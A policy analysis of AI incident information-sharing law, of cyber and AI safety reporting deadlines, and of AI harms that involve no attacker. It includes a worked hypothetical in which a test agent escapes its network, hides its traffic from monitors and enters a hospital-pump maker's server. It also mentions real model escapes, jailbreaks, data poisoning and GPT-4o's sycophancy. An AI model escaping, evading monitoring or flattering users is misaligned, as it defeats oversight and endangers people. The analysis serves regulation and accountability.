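
Now suppose there is no attacker. After a model update, the agent starts confusing customers who share a surname and sends one woman's medical records to another. The insurer wants to tell other insurers the model's version, how often the error occurs, and that requiring a policy number prevents it.

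This is a loss of confidentiality, and the insurer's security team might well record it as a cybersecurity incident. However, nobody made an unauthorised effort to get the records, so the error is probably not a "cybersecurity threat", which means the description is not an indicator and the policy-number check is not a defensive measure. The insurer can still share all this, but the model's developer could sue over a confidentiality clause. If the insurers then agreed to stop buying the model, they would have no special protection from antitrust law.

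The insurer's lawyer could argue that the error is also a security vulnerability, because a criminal might file a claim under a stranger's surname to get the stranger's records. That argument might succeed for a description of how to exploit the error, but it would be weaker for the error rate or the complaints from honest customers, which other insurers would need most. The insurer would therefore have an incentive to warn only about a possible crime and leave out the accident that had happened.

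An escaped agent falls between these cases. The statute does not require a human attacker, so Hugging Face could have shared traces of the July break-in under its protection even before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI could similarly have shared the software flaw that the models exploited. OpenAI's records of the models' reasoning are harder to classify, since they help explain the behaviour but may not be necessary to identify the threat.

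The same reading gives the Forum's members uneven protection, as the table shows.

| Information shared through the Forum | Does the 2015 Act probably cover it? |
|---|---|
| Traces of an attempt to steal a model | Yes |
| A method of poisoning training data | Yes |
| A jailbreak that makes an agent reveal private files | Yes |
| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon | Doubtful |
| A finding that a model can design a weapon | Probably not |

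The statute defines security controls as protections for systems and information. A model's refusal to describe a weapon protects people outside the system, so bypassing it may not count as defeating a security control. A user who bypasses it may also have only broken the terms of service. The finding about a model's abilities doesn't describe an attack, although it may be the most dangerous and commercially sensitive item on the list.

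Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the present wording covers "a lot of what we need for AI". But he wants Congress to add AI terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. That example still involves an attacker, so such an update would help developers share information about attacks on their models but would not help with the insurer's surname error.

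### A law with a few days left

The Act has lapsed twice since its original ten-year term ended, and Congress has kept it alive by attaching short extensions to spending laws.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a short extension |
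| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| From 3 February 2026 | In force, first until 30 September and now until 11 December |

The latest extension of the Act, Public Law 119-103, took effect on 2 September, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). In early December 2026 the Act still applies, but it will expire within days unless Congress acts. Information shared before the Act expires stays protected afterwards, so a company with a qualifying attack trace has good reason to send it now instead of waiting for a complete investigation.

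Most of the opposition comes from Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act. He will accept a long renewal only with new limits on government contacts with social media companies. He wants to prevent a repeat of what he regards as CISA's efforts to restrict speech, although the agency and the Act have the same initials but little else in common. Democrats won the Senate in November, so Paul will lose the chair in January.

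At the start of November, thirty-five business groups asked Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the information-sharing law by ten years. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the bill includes the extension but the Senate version doesn't. The groups argue that AI has almost eliminated the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, so defenders have to warn each other faster. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that experts consulted by Congress's auditor also want a long renewal.

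Companies can still share information when the Act lapses, but Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* warned that the risk rises particularly for exchanges between private companies. ISACs and the Forum depend on these exchanges.

### The council that sheltered discussions

Companies lost a second kind of protection when DHS ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025, with little explanation. Since 2006, CIPAC had given infrastructure operators and federal agencies a place to talk privately. Several industry representatives said their sectors then stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government, Smart Cities Dive reported.

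Its replacement is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). DHS published the notice creating it on 1 July 2026. CISA manages the new councils and approves their members. Each council covers a single sector, a problem that crosses sectors, an industry that spans several sectors, or a region. The industry councils seem to suit AI developers, which serve many sectors.

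ANCHOR-CI is exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally opens such meetings to the public. CIPAC was also exempt, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, although CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* presents the exemption as a difference between the two. They do differ in liability protections, which DHS left out of ANCHOR-CI. Under CIPAC, these protections let executives discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

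ANCHOR-CI meetings are private but lack legal protection comparable to CIPAC's. This gap matters more for AI accidents than for attacks. The 2015 Act protects particular kinds of information, so a company with traces of an attack can still rely on it while it remains in force. Because CIPAC protected the discussion itself, a utility could perhaps have described a forecasting model that nearly caused a blackout without first having to show that an attacker was involved.

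### Whether safety failures need a shield

Some companies would probably share more about malfunctions if Congress gave them legal protection. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* reports that many were reluctant to discuss their weaknesses after the Clinton administration called for ISACs in the 1990s, often because of legal concerns. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, says industry leaders relied on CIPAC's protections to speak candidly. CyberScoop reported that Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association told Congress much the same. Both represent organisations that would benefit from protection, so the reports that some sectors went quiet after CIPAC closed are better evidence, because they describe what companies did.

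Daniel's experience counts against the strongest version of the claim, because he has not seen "too much change" in sharing while the Act's future has been uncertain. But his members already knew and trusted each other, and he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. An AI developer that has never told a competitor about a malfunction is more like those new organisations.

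All of this evidence is about cybersecurity, where the company sharing the information is usually the victim. After an AI malfunction, the company is more likely to be the defendant, which gives it a stronger reason to keep quiet. Several developers did disclose their models' escapes in summer 2026 without a special law. But Hugging Face had already announced that it had been broken into and had gone to the police, so OpenAI would have taken a large risk by staying silent. A fault that no outsider has noticed would be a harder test of whether companies share voluntarily.

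The people harmed also have more to lose from secrecy. If Congress simply extended the Act to malfunctions, a developer could report to an ISAC and to CISA that its chatbot had encouraged several users to harm themselves. Journalists could not get the report through a freedom of information request, and a consumer protection agency might be unable to base a case on it. Closed council meetings would add to the secrecy, although AFCEA notes that CISA must post the agendas.

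A narrower law could avoid most of this by protecting a company from lawsuits and antitrust claims over warning others, while leaving injured people free to sue over the malfunction. Regulators would keep their access to the company's records, and the company would still have to file any mandatory reports. The current Act's ban on regulatory use of shared information should not carry over, because a faulty product may keep hurting people after the warning, whereas a stolen file is already gone. The Act already lets the government use shared information to prevent a specific threat of death or serious injury.

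No such law appears close to adoption. On 12 November, the White House task force discussed how to let infrastructure operators disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, but the discussion was about attacks rather than malfunctions, and the task force has announced no new protection. If Congress wanted to try legal protection for reporting malfunctions, it could make the protection expire after a short term and require the ISACs to publish how many reports they received, without naming the senders. Legislators would then have some evidence of whether the protection had produced any warnings before they renewed it.

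## Meeting cyber and AI safety reporting deadlines for one event

Warning other companies about an incident is usually voluntary, but the law requires some reports to governments. A developer whose AI agent breaks into someone else's system now has to check two sets of deadlines. Cybersecurity laws mostly require a first report within one to three days. The newer AI laws allow one to 15 days, cover different events and require reports to different authorities.

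### The two sets of duties

The main US cybersecurity reporting duty, created by the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), is not yet in force. Congress passed the act in 2022, but companies don't have to report until CISA finishes the rule implementing it. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to complete it. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it was still pending on 10 November. Major federal rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so this one is unlikely to bind any company by mid-January. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA.

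It is also unclear which companies the final rule will cover. The 2024 proposal would have covered most companies above a certain size in critical sectors, including information technology, so it would probably have included the largest AI developers. But many commenters wanted a narrower scope, and CISA gathered more views at town halls in June (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*).

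Two European cybersecurity laws already apply. The NIS2 Directive mainly covers medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including hospitals, cloud providers and makers of medical devices. The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of software and connected products, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026.

Three US states have passed very similar AI safety laws: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. California's is in force. The other two start on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three apply to "frontier developers", which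 train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers all have the same duty to report, but the laws penalize only those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen applicants for public benefits, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", a phrase quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines in days instead.

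| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports to whom | Time limit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (rule pending) | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | Covered infrastructure companies to CISA | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after a ransom payment | No fixed fine; CISA can issue a subpoena and the government can sue |
| NIS2 | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or considerable damage | Organisations in listed sectors to the national CSIRT or regulator | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month after that | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover for "essential" organisations; €7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones |
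| Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability in a product, or a severe incident affecting its security | Manufacturers to a national CSIRT and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | 24 hours, then 72; final report 14 days after a fix, or a month after notifying an incident | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation |
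| New York RAISE Act | The same | Frontier developers to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Frontier developers to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours from reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | Providers to the market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Set by each member state |
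| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Signatories to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | None under the code; €15 million or 3% of turnover under the Act |

Where the EU laws give both a sum and a percentage, the higher one is the maximum. All three states also require notice within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That notice goes to the appropriate police or public safety authority.

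Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet. It officially took effect on 2 August 2026, but it applies only to systems that are legally high-risk, and the high-risk rules have been postponed. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley, made that change. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says the rules for the main list of high-risk uses will now apply from 2 December 2027.

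### What the AI laws take from security

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
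- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The state AI laws list theft of model weights alongside loss of control, but they count the theft as an incident only when someone is hurt, whereas cybersecurity definitions count the theft itself. A developer that lost its best model to a foreign intelligence service might therefore not have to report the theft to California for months. The narrow wording seems deliberate, because the whistleblower part of SB 53 has a broader version that also counts damage to property.

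The EU code handles this better because it counts both theft of a model's weights and a model copying itself to outside systems as serious cybersecurity breaches, with five days to report either. Responders may not know on the first day whether a person or the model moved the files, but they don't need to know this to work out which deadline applies.

New York and Illinois also took their timing from security law. Their 72-hour deadline runs from a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, as CIRCIA's does, so a developer can't postpone it by declining to reach a formal conclusion. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when the period began. Pozza and colleagues describe the 72-hour limit as one of New York's marked departures from the Californian model. Article 73 instead follows the EU's medical device regulation, which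 deals with products that hurt people and has the same limits of 15, ten and two days.

The AI laws also cover harms that cybersecurity law does not. The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control, but no security breach is required. A chatbot whose bad advice put one patient in hospital would not meet these thresholds, and bad advice would be hard to classify as a loss of control.

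Article 73 of the AI Act sets a much lower threshold for reporting. Serious incidents under the Act include serious harm to one person's health and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider may have to report that its model wrongly refused benefits to one group of people.

### An agent in a pump maker's server

Suppose a large Californian developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking ability. The developer has signed the EU code and already sells an earlier version of the model in Europe. At 09:00 on Monday 11 January 2027, an engineer in San Francisco reads the weekend's logs and learns that the agent left its isolated network. The monitors missed this because the agent disguised its traffic as a routine software update. The agent then used an unknown flaw in another company's remote-access software to enter a server in Belgium.

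The server belongs to a firm that makes infusion pumps for hospitals. The agent copied maintenance records and could have reached the system that sends updates to the pumps. Nobody knows of any injury. The developer stops the agent and, at 11:00 (20:00 in Brussels), calls the pump maker and the software company.

The table assumes that each company learns the facts at those times. Limits in hours are elapsed time, so the time zones don't change them. For limits in days, 11 January is day zero.

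| Deadline | Report | From and to | Is it owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 12 January, 09:00 San Francisco | Imminent danger, under the three state laws | Developer to a police or public safety authority | Only if this is a critical safety incident and patients are in danger |
| Tuesday 12 January, 20:00 Brussels | NIS2 early warning | Pump maker to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium | Probably |
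| Tuesday 12 January, 20:00 Brussels | Cyber Resilience Act early warning | Software company to a CSIRT and ENISA | Doubtful, because there may be no "malicious actor" |
| Wednesday 13 January | EU code, critical infrastructure | Developer to the AI Office | Not unless hospitals suffer serious disruption |
| Thursday 14 January, 09:00 San Francisco | RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Developer to New York's AI office, and to Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General | Doubtful; depends on the deception |
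| Thursday 14 January, 09:00 San Francisco | CIRCIA | Developer to CISA | No, unless the rule is in effect and covers the event |
| Thursday 14 January, 20:00 Brussels | NIS2 and Cyber Resilience Act notifications | As for the early warnings | As for the early warnings |
| Saturday 16 January | EU code, cybersecurity breach | Developer to the AI Office | Doubtful, because the model was under test |
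| Thursday 21 January | EU code and Article 73, death | Developer to the AI Office or national authority | No known death |
| Tuesday 26 January | California SB 53 | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | Doubtful, for the same reason as in New York |
| Tuesday 26 January | EU code and Article 73, other serious harm | Developer to the AI Office or national authority | Not yet under the code; Article 73 probably doesn't apply |
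| Sunday 14 February | NIS2 final report | Pump maker to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium | Yes, if it notified on 14 January |

The Saturday deadline is slightly uncertain. Under a general EU regulation, a time limit in days that ends on a weekend moves to the next working day, which would be Monday 18 January. But that regulation governs legal acts, and the code is a voluntary document, so the extension may not apply. The developer should therefore send the report by Saturday.

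The Cyber Resilience Act's final report is due within 14 days of a fix for the flaw becoming available, so its deadline is not yet set. If the maintenance records name any patients, the pump maker must also notify the Belgian data protection authority by 20:00 on Thursday, unless those patients are unlikely to be at risk.

The reports differ in content. The three states require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description, though their reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The pump maker must say in its early warning whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious cause and whether other countries could be affected. Its 72-hour notification adds an assessment of severity and any indicators of compromise. The report to the AI Office must cover the harm, the chain of events and the model's part in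 it.

None of these laws requires the developer to call the pump maker, so the developer could meet all its own deadlines while the pump maker remained unaware that someone had been in its server. The pump maker's deadlines start when the developer calls, so if the developer waited a week, the Belgian authority might also hear nothing for a week. The October 2026 *Key Practices* include telling affected organisations, but they are voluntary.

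### Doubts about the test

The state laws exclude deception by a model during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The developer designed its test to elicit hacking, not the agent's deception of the monitors, so the exclusion probably doesn't help the developer. The developer would have a better argument if it had been testing whether the agent would evade monitoring, although it would still be strange to treat a real Belgian server as part of the evaluation.

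It doesn't matter that the model is unreleased either, because the definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only started training a frontier model, and the states ask about internal use on their forms. It is harder to establish whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The case that it did is fairly strong, since the agent hid from its developer and reached a system connected to hospital pumps, but a lawyer could reply that it only copied some maintenance records.

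The EU AI Act's research exemption covers testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers apply it to the test escapes of summer 2026. But the developer's older version is already on the market, and the AI Office might regard the new one as a version of the same model. The exemption is also harder to apply to an event that had effects outside the laboratory.

### Doubts about the missing attacker

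NIS2 reporting works well for incidents with no attacker. NIS2 defines an incident as any event that compromises data or services, and malice is only a detail to include in the early warning. The pump maker can report that an AI agent under test entered its server and that the company knows of no human attacker.

The Cyber Resilience Act fits this event less well. It counts a vulnerability as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited it without the system owner's permission. The agent had no permission, but calling it malicious requires judging its motives, and the developer meant no harm to the pump maker. The software company might conclude that it doesn't have to report, even though criminals could find the same flaw. It should report anyway, since the Act allows voluntary notifications and the flaw exposes other customers.

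An injury would settle much of the argument over the state laws. Suppose the developer learns at 15:00 San Francisco time on Wednesday 13 January that a pump with altered settings has given a patient too much medicine, and that the agent caused it. This is a loss of control causing bodily injury, so nobody would need to debate deception or catastrophic risk. Reports to New York and Illinois would be due on that ground by 15:00 on Saturday 16 January, and the report to California by 28 January. If other pumps might also have altered settings, the developer would have 24 hours to alert an authority that could protect the patients, most sensibly one in Belgium.

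Reporting when in doubt carries fairly little risk for the developer. All three states exempt these reports from public records requests and accept amended versions later. Reporting to the AI Office is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. The developer should still expect other officials to read its reports, because California law allows the state to share them with the federal government, among others. A sensible approach would be to prepare one short factual account by Wednesday evening and send it to every authority whose deadline might apply, with a sentence explaining the doubt.

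Where Article 73 applies, the provider must tell the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Stopping the agent would be fine, but retraining the model that week to fix the problem could destroy evidence.

### Provisions against double reporting

Each of the three state laws lets a developer comply by following a federal rule. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and breaking that standard violates state law. New York copied this arrangement but requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report when it files the report. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include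 equivalent independent audits.

These provisions don't help in January, because no federal law requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Even with a final rule, CIRCIA would be a poor substitute because it covers cyber incidents but not, for example, a model deceiving its developer in the laboratory. The states could designate the *Key Practices*, which are federal guidance, only if they accepted the advice in them on notifying government as equivalent to a legal deadline.

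Each of the three state laws also makes its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, so a developer that reports to New York must still report to Illinois. This adds little work, because the states ask for nearly the same information and the developer can send the same page to all of them by the earliest deadline. The 24-hour warning is simpler still. None of the states requires the developer to contact its own police or safety agency, so one call to the right authority could satisfy all three.

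CIRCIA exempts a company that already gives another federal agency substantially similar information in a similar time, if CISA has an agreement with that agency. The exemption does not cover reports to state or foreign regulators. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Even if that effort succeeds, it will mainly help companies with several federal regulators.

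Article 73 of the EU AI Act has two exceptions, one for some providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws and one for medical devices, which have their own regime. In both cases, the AI Act report covers only breaches of fundamental rights. If a pump's own high-risk AI system gave a wrong dose, its maker would report the injury under medical device law and would not repeat it under the AI Act. But the agent that entered the server was not part of the pump, so the exception does not apply to its developer. The European Commission expected more overlaps and invited examples of how Article 73 interacts with other reporting duties in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latham & Watkins notes that the draft guidance addresses these interactions.

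In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single portal, run by ENISA, for reports under NIS2, data protection law and several other laws, but not the AI Act. Member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported the next day that negotiations with the other EU institutions were still to come, so the portal is unlikely to exist in time for this incident.

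These provisions are all meant to stop one company from reporting the same thing twice. In the pump case, the duplication is mostly between companies. The developer, the pump maker and the software company each report part of the event to different authorities, and no provision ensures that anyone combines their reports.

### One reporting point or several

The first argument for a single reporting point is the workload. In the worst case, the developer reports to six recipients in its first week: an authority that can protect patients, New York's AI office, two Illinois bodies, the AI Office and California, which it may as well tell early. The people who best understand the event have to check those reports while they are still working out what the agent did. Utilities have a similar complaint about ordinary cyber incidents. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* reports that a panel held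 by Congress's auditor heard that one incident can require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions. Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy, but the laws themselves support this claim.

A single recipient could also connect the reports. The Belgian authority would have the pump maker's network traces, and the AI Office would have the developer's account of the model. An analyst with both could check whether the agent reached any other companies, and would notice if the two reports disagreed.

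One argument against sending every report to a single security agency is that the current recipients need different information. A CSIRT needs technical traces within hours so that it can warn other organisations. The AI Office needs an explanation of the model's behaviour, which takes longer and requires different specialists. A single agency might share the network addresses promptly but leave the explanation unread. A combined database would also be a very attractive target for attackers, because it would hold details of unfixed flaws and of models that can exploit them. If the agency lost staff, as CISA has, its handling of every kind of report would get worse at once.

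A single reporting point could not remove the legal differences either. A report filed in Washington can't fulfill a Belgian company's duty under Belgian law. Within the US, a common reporting trigger would either require AI developers to report many more events or exclude some that the states wanted reported. State officials may also value receiving reports directly, without relying on a federal agency to pass them on.

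Most of these objections apply to a single recipient and are much weaker against a single form. Every authority could accept the same first notice, stating what happened, when, which system was involved, who might be in danger and whom to call. A portal could send it to each authority the company selects, record the submission time for each deadline and give every copy the same reference number. The later, more detailed reports could stay separate. The developer would still have to decide which laws apply, but it could send the first notice before doing so. If the pump maker put the same reference number on its own report, the authorities could match the two reports on the first day.

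## Handling AI harms that involve no attacker

An organisation can meet a reporting deadline only if someone has noticed the incident. When an AI system harms people and no attacker is involved, noticing the incident is often the hardest part. The system may have malfunctioned, or it may have worked as designed in a setting where that design caused harm. In either case its logs can look normal, and the people who know something is wrong are usually outside the organisation that runs it.

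### How common these harms are

A 2021 In-Q-Tel study of 169 AI incidents reported in the public media found no attacker in 95 percent of them. According to Brennen, In-Q-Tel carried out the study with the law firm BNH.AI. The press misses break-ins that are hushed up, but it also misses accidents, because someone refused a loan by a faulty model may never learn that a model was involved. Attacks could have been as common as accidents only if journalists were 19 times as likely to report an accident as an attack. That gap seems too large, so accidents very probably outnumbered attacks at the time. The figure is now mostly of historical interest because cheap tools for faking voices and videos came later.

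Newer counts mostly rely on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that accepts reports from anyone. The database describes its contents as "public incidents", not as all the incidents known to the industry. Many of its early entries came from a research assistant who searched Google and read the promising links on the first three pages of results.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts a random sample of 200 of these incidents by how the harm came about. AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions and biased output, played a part in 89. Two other causes involve no attacker: people who fail to catch a system's mistakes, and working systems that cause harm because of where people deploy them. Starbucks, for example, used software to match workers' shifts to the expected number of customers, and hours became so erratic that workers struggled to plan their finances or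 their lives outside work. Most of the sample had unintentional causes, although Hoffmann counted borderline cases as unintentional unless she had evidence otherwise.

Deliberate misuse has grown quickly. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publishes a language model's classification of the whole database, which labels about half of the incidents as intentional. In its yearly figures, the intentional share rises every year from 2021 to 2025. Tools that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

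Few of these deliberate incidents are attacks on an AI system. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies most of the recent malicious incidents as fraud, scams or targeted attacks, and very few as cyberattacks. For example, a criminal who clones a woman's voice to get money from her father is using a voice generator that works correctly. The father has lost his savings, but nobody has broken into a system, so a procedure for protecting AI systems would not help him much.

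The OECD's monitor collects news reports and defines an incident by the harm, so its totals include both malfunctions and attacks. One entry, *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), covers drone crashes, a fire and boats that went out of control, as well as a vulnerability to electronic warfare. Anyone calculating the share of incidents without an attacker would first have to split entries like this one.

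All these counts also depend on what gets reported. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* that a raw count combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × chance that someone reports the harm

If journalists were five times as likely to report a deliberate incident as an accidental one, a database with equal numbers of each would imply that five out of six actual incidents were accidents. The factor of five is invented, but Hoffmann suspects a bias in this direction because misuse makes for more dramatic stories and has driven much of the recent debate. The 95 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for the present, but harm without an attacker is still a very large part of the total and may well be most of it.

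### The flattering chatbot

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million active users. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the cause. During this kind of training, a model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and the model becomes more likely to give answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor flattery because people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked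 beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried the candidate version before its release and thought it felt off. Team members set up an internal chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. But in trials, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day, and OpenAI released it anyway. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

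In March, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had already received a wave of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Those emails came before the April update, so part of the problem was older than the version OpenAI withdrew.

A security monitoring team would have seen nothing wrong, because the servers were working, no data was leaking and nobody was misusing an account. The product figures were misleading, since an analyst who looked at ratings and daily visits would have concluded that the update was a success.

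Only OpenAI could stop the model, and it acted quickly once it decided to. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model's behaviour was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Altman told users on X on 29 April, and OpenAI published a statement that night and the longer account on 2 May. The company admitted that it had not announced the update properly and had given too little detail in its release notes. Public posts were a reasonable way to reach hundreds of millions of people, but they were unlikely to reach those who most needed them. Someone who had stopped taking a medicine that weekend because ChatGPT approved would have needed to hear that the approval was worthless, rather than that the model's personality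 had changed.

The consequences lasted much longer than the update. On 12 June 2026, a group of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, child safety and other subjects, as Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported.

### The home-care algorithm

Through Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, Arkansas pays for carers to help people with disabilities at home. The state introduced an algorithm that set each person's hours of care from the answers to a health questionnaire. Hoffmann reports that many people lost a large part of their hours even though their health and needs had not changed since the previous year.

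The people who lost care noticed immediately and complained, but neither the state agency nor the company that supplied the algorithm found anything wrong until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. It handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy incorrectly, and it had miscalculated the hours of care for more than 19 percent of the people in the programme.

Nothing in this case would have shown up in a security log either, because the software took in a questionnaire and returned a number, as it was supposed to. But the agency could have found evidence in its own files by looking for people whose hours fell while their answers stayed the same. It could also have checked 20 randomly chosen files by hand. With an error rate of 19 percent, the chance that none of them contained an error would have been 0.81²⁰, or about 1.5 percent. The reviewer would have needed to know how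 the algorithm was meant to treat each condition, but a day or two of work would very probably have found the problem.

The agency could at any time have restored the previous year's hours while it investigated. The supplier could have corrected the software. The people affected could do neither, and they learned why their hours had been cut only because the case reached a court. Many others in their position could not afford a lawsuit.

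### What goes missing without an attacker

The two systems have little in common technically, but the same things were missing in both cases.

| What security responders usually have | GPT-4o update | Arkansas algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A technical trace | None; ratings and visits looked good | None; the software returned a number as usual |
| Damage concentrated in one place | Spread over as many as 500 million users | Spread over separate households |
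| A victim inside the organisation | Users and people close to them | People with disabilities |
| A threshold for declaring an incident | Testers' doubts did not block the release | Complaints did not lead to an inspection |
| A sound version to restore | The previous version also flattered users | Last year's hours, as a stopgap |

When a harm leaves no trace, the affected organisation has no technical indicator to send to others. If a second state had bought the same algorithm, Arkansas could not have given it a hostile address to look for. The nearest equivalent is a test case, such as a completed questionnaire for a person with cerebral palsy and the correct number of care hours. Another agency could run that through its own copy in minutes. Information is easier to share when an agent exceeds its task, because the agent's actions usually leave records.

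Harm spread thinly across many users is hard to detect, even for a company that is looking for it. As a hypothetical example, a flattering model that seriously harms one user in 100,000 would harm 5,000 people among 500 million users. In a trial with 100,000 users, the company should expect one case, and there is a 37 percent chance that there are none. Each complaint also looks like an exception. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* whether harm from one model to many people should count as one incident or many, and nobody has settled this. Counting one incident per model would give a disaster the same count as a minor problem, while counting one per person may create more incidents than the company can process.

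Because the victims are outsiders, the organisation also has less reason to investigate. A company whose files are stolen bears the loss itself, whereas OpenAI's update looked like growth, and cuts in care hours may look like savings in a state's accounts. This is the problem that better software is least likely to fix, since the organisation has to want to find out that results it considers good include harm to other people.

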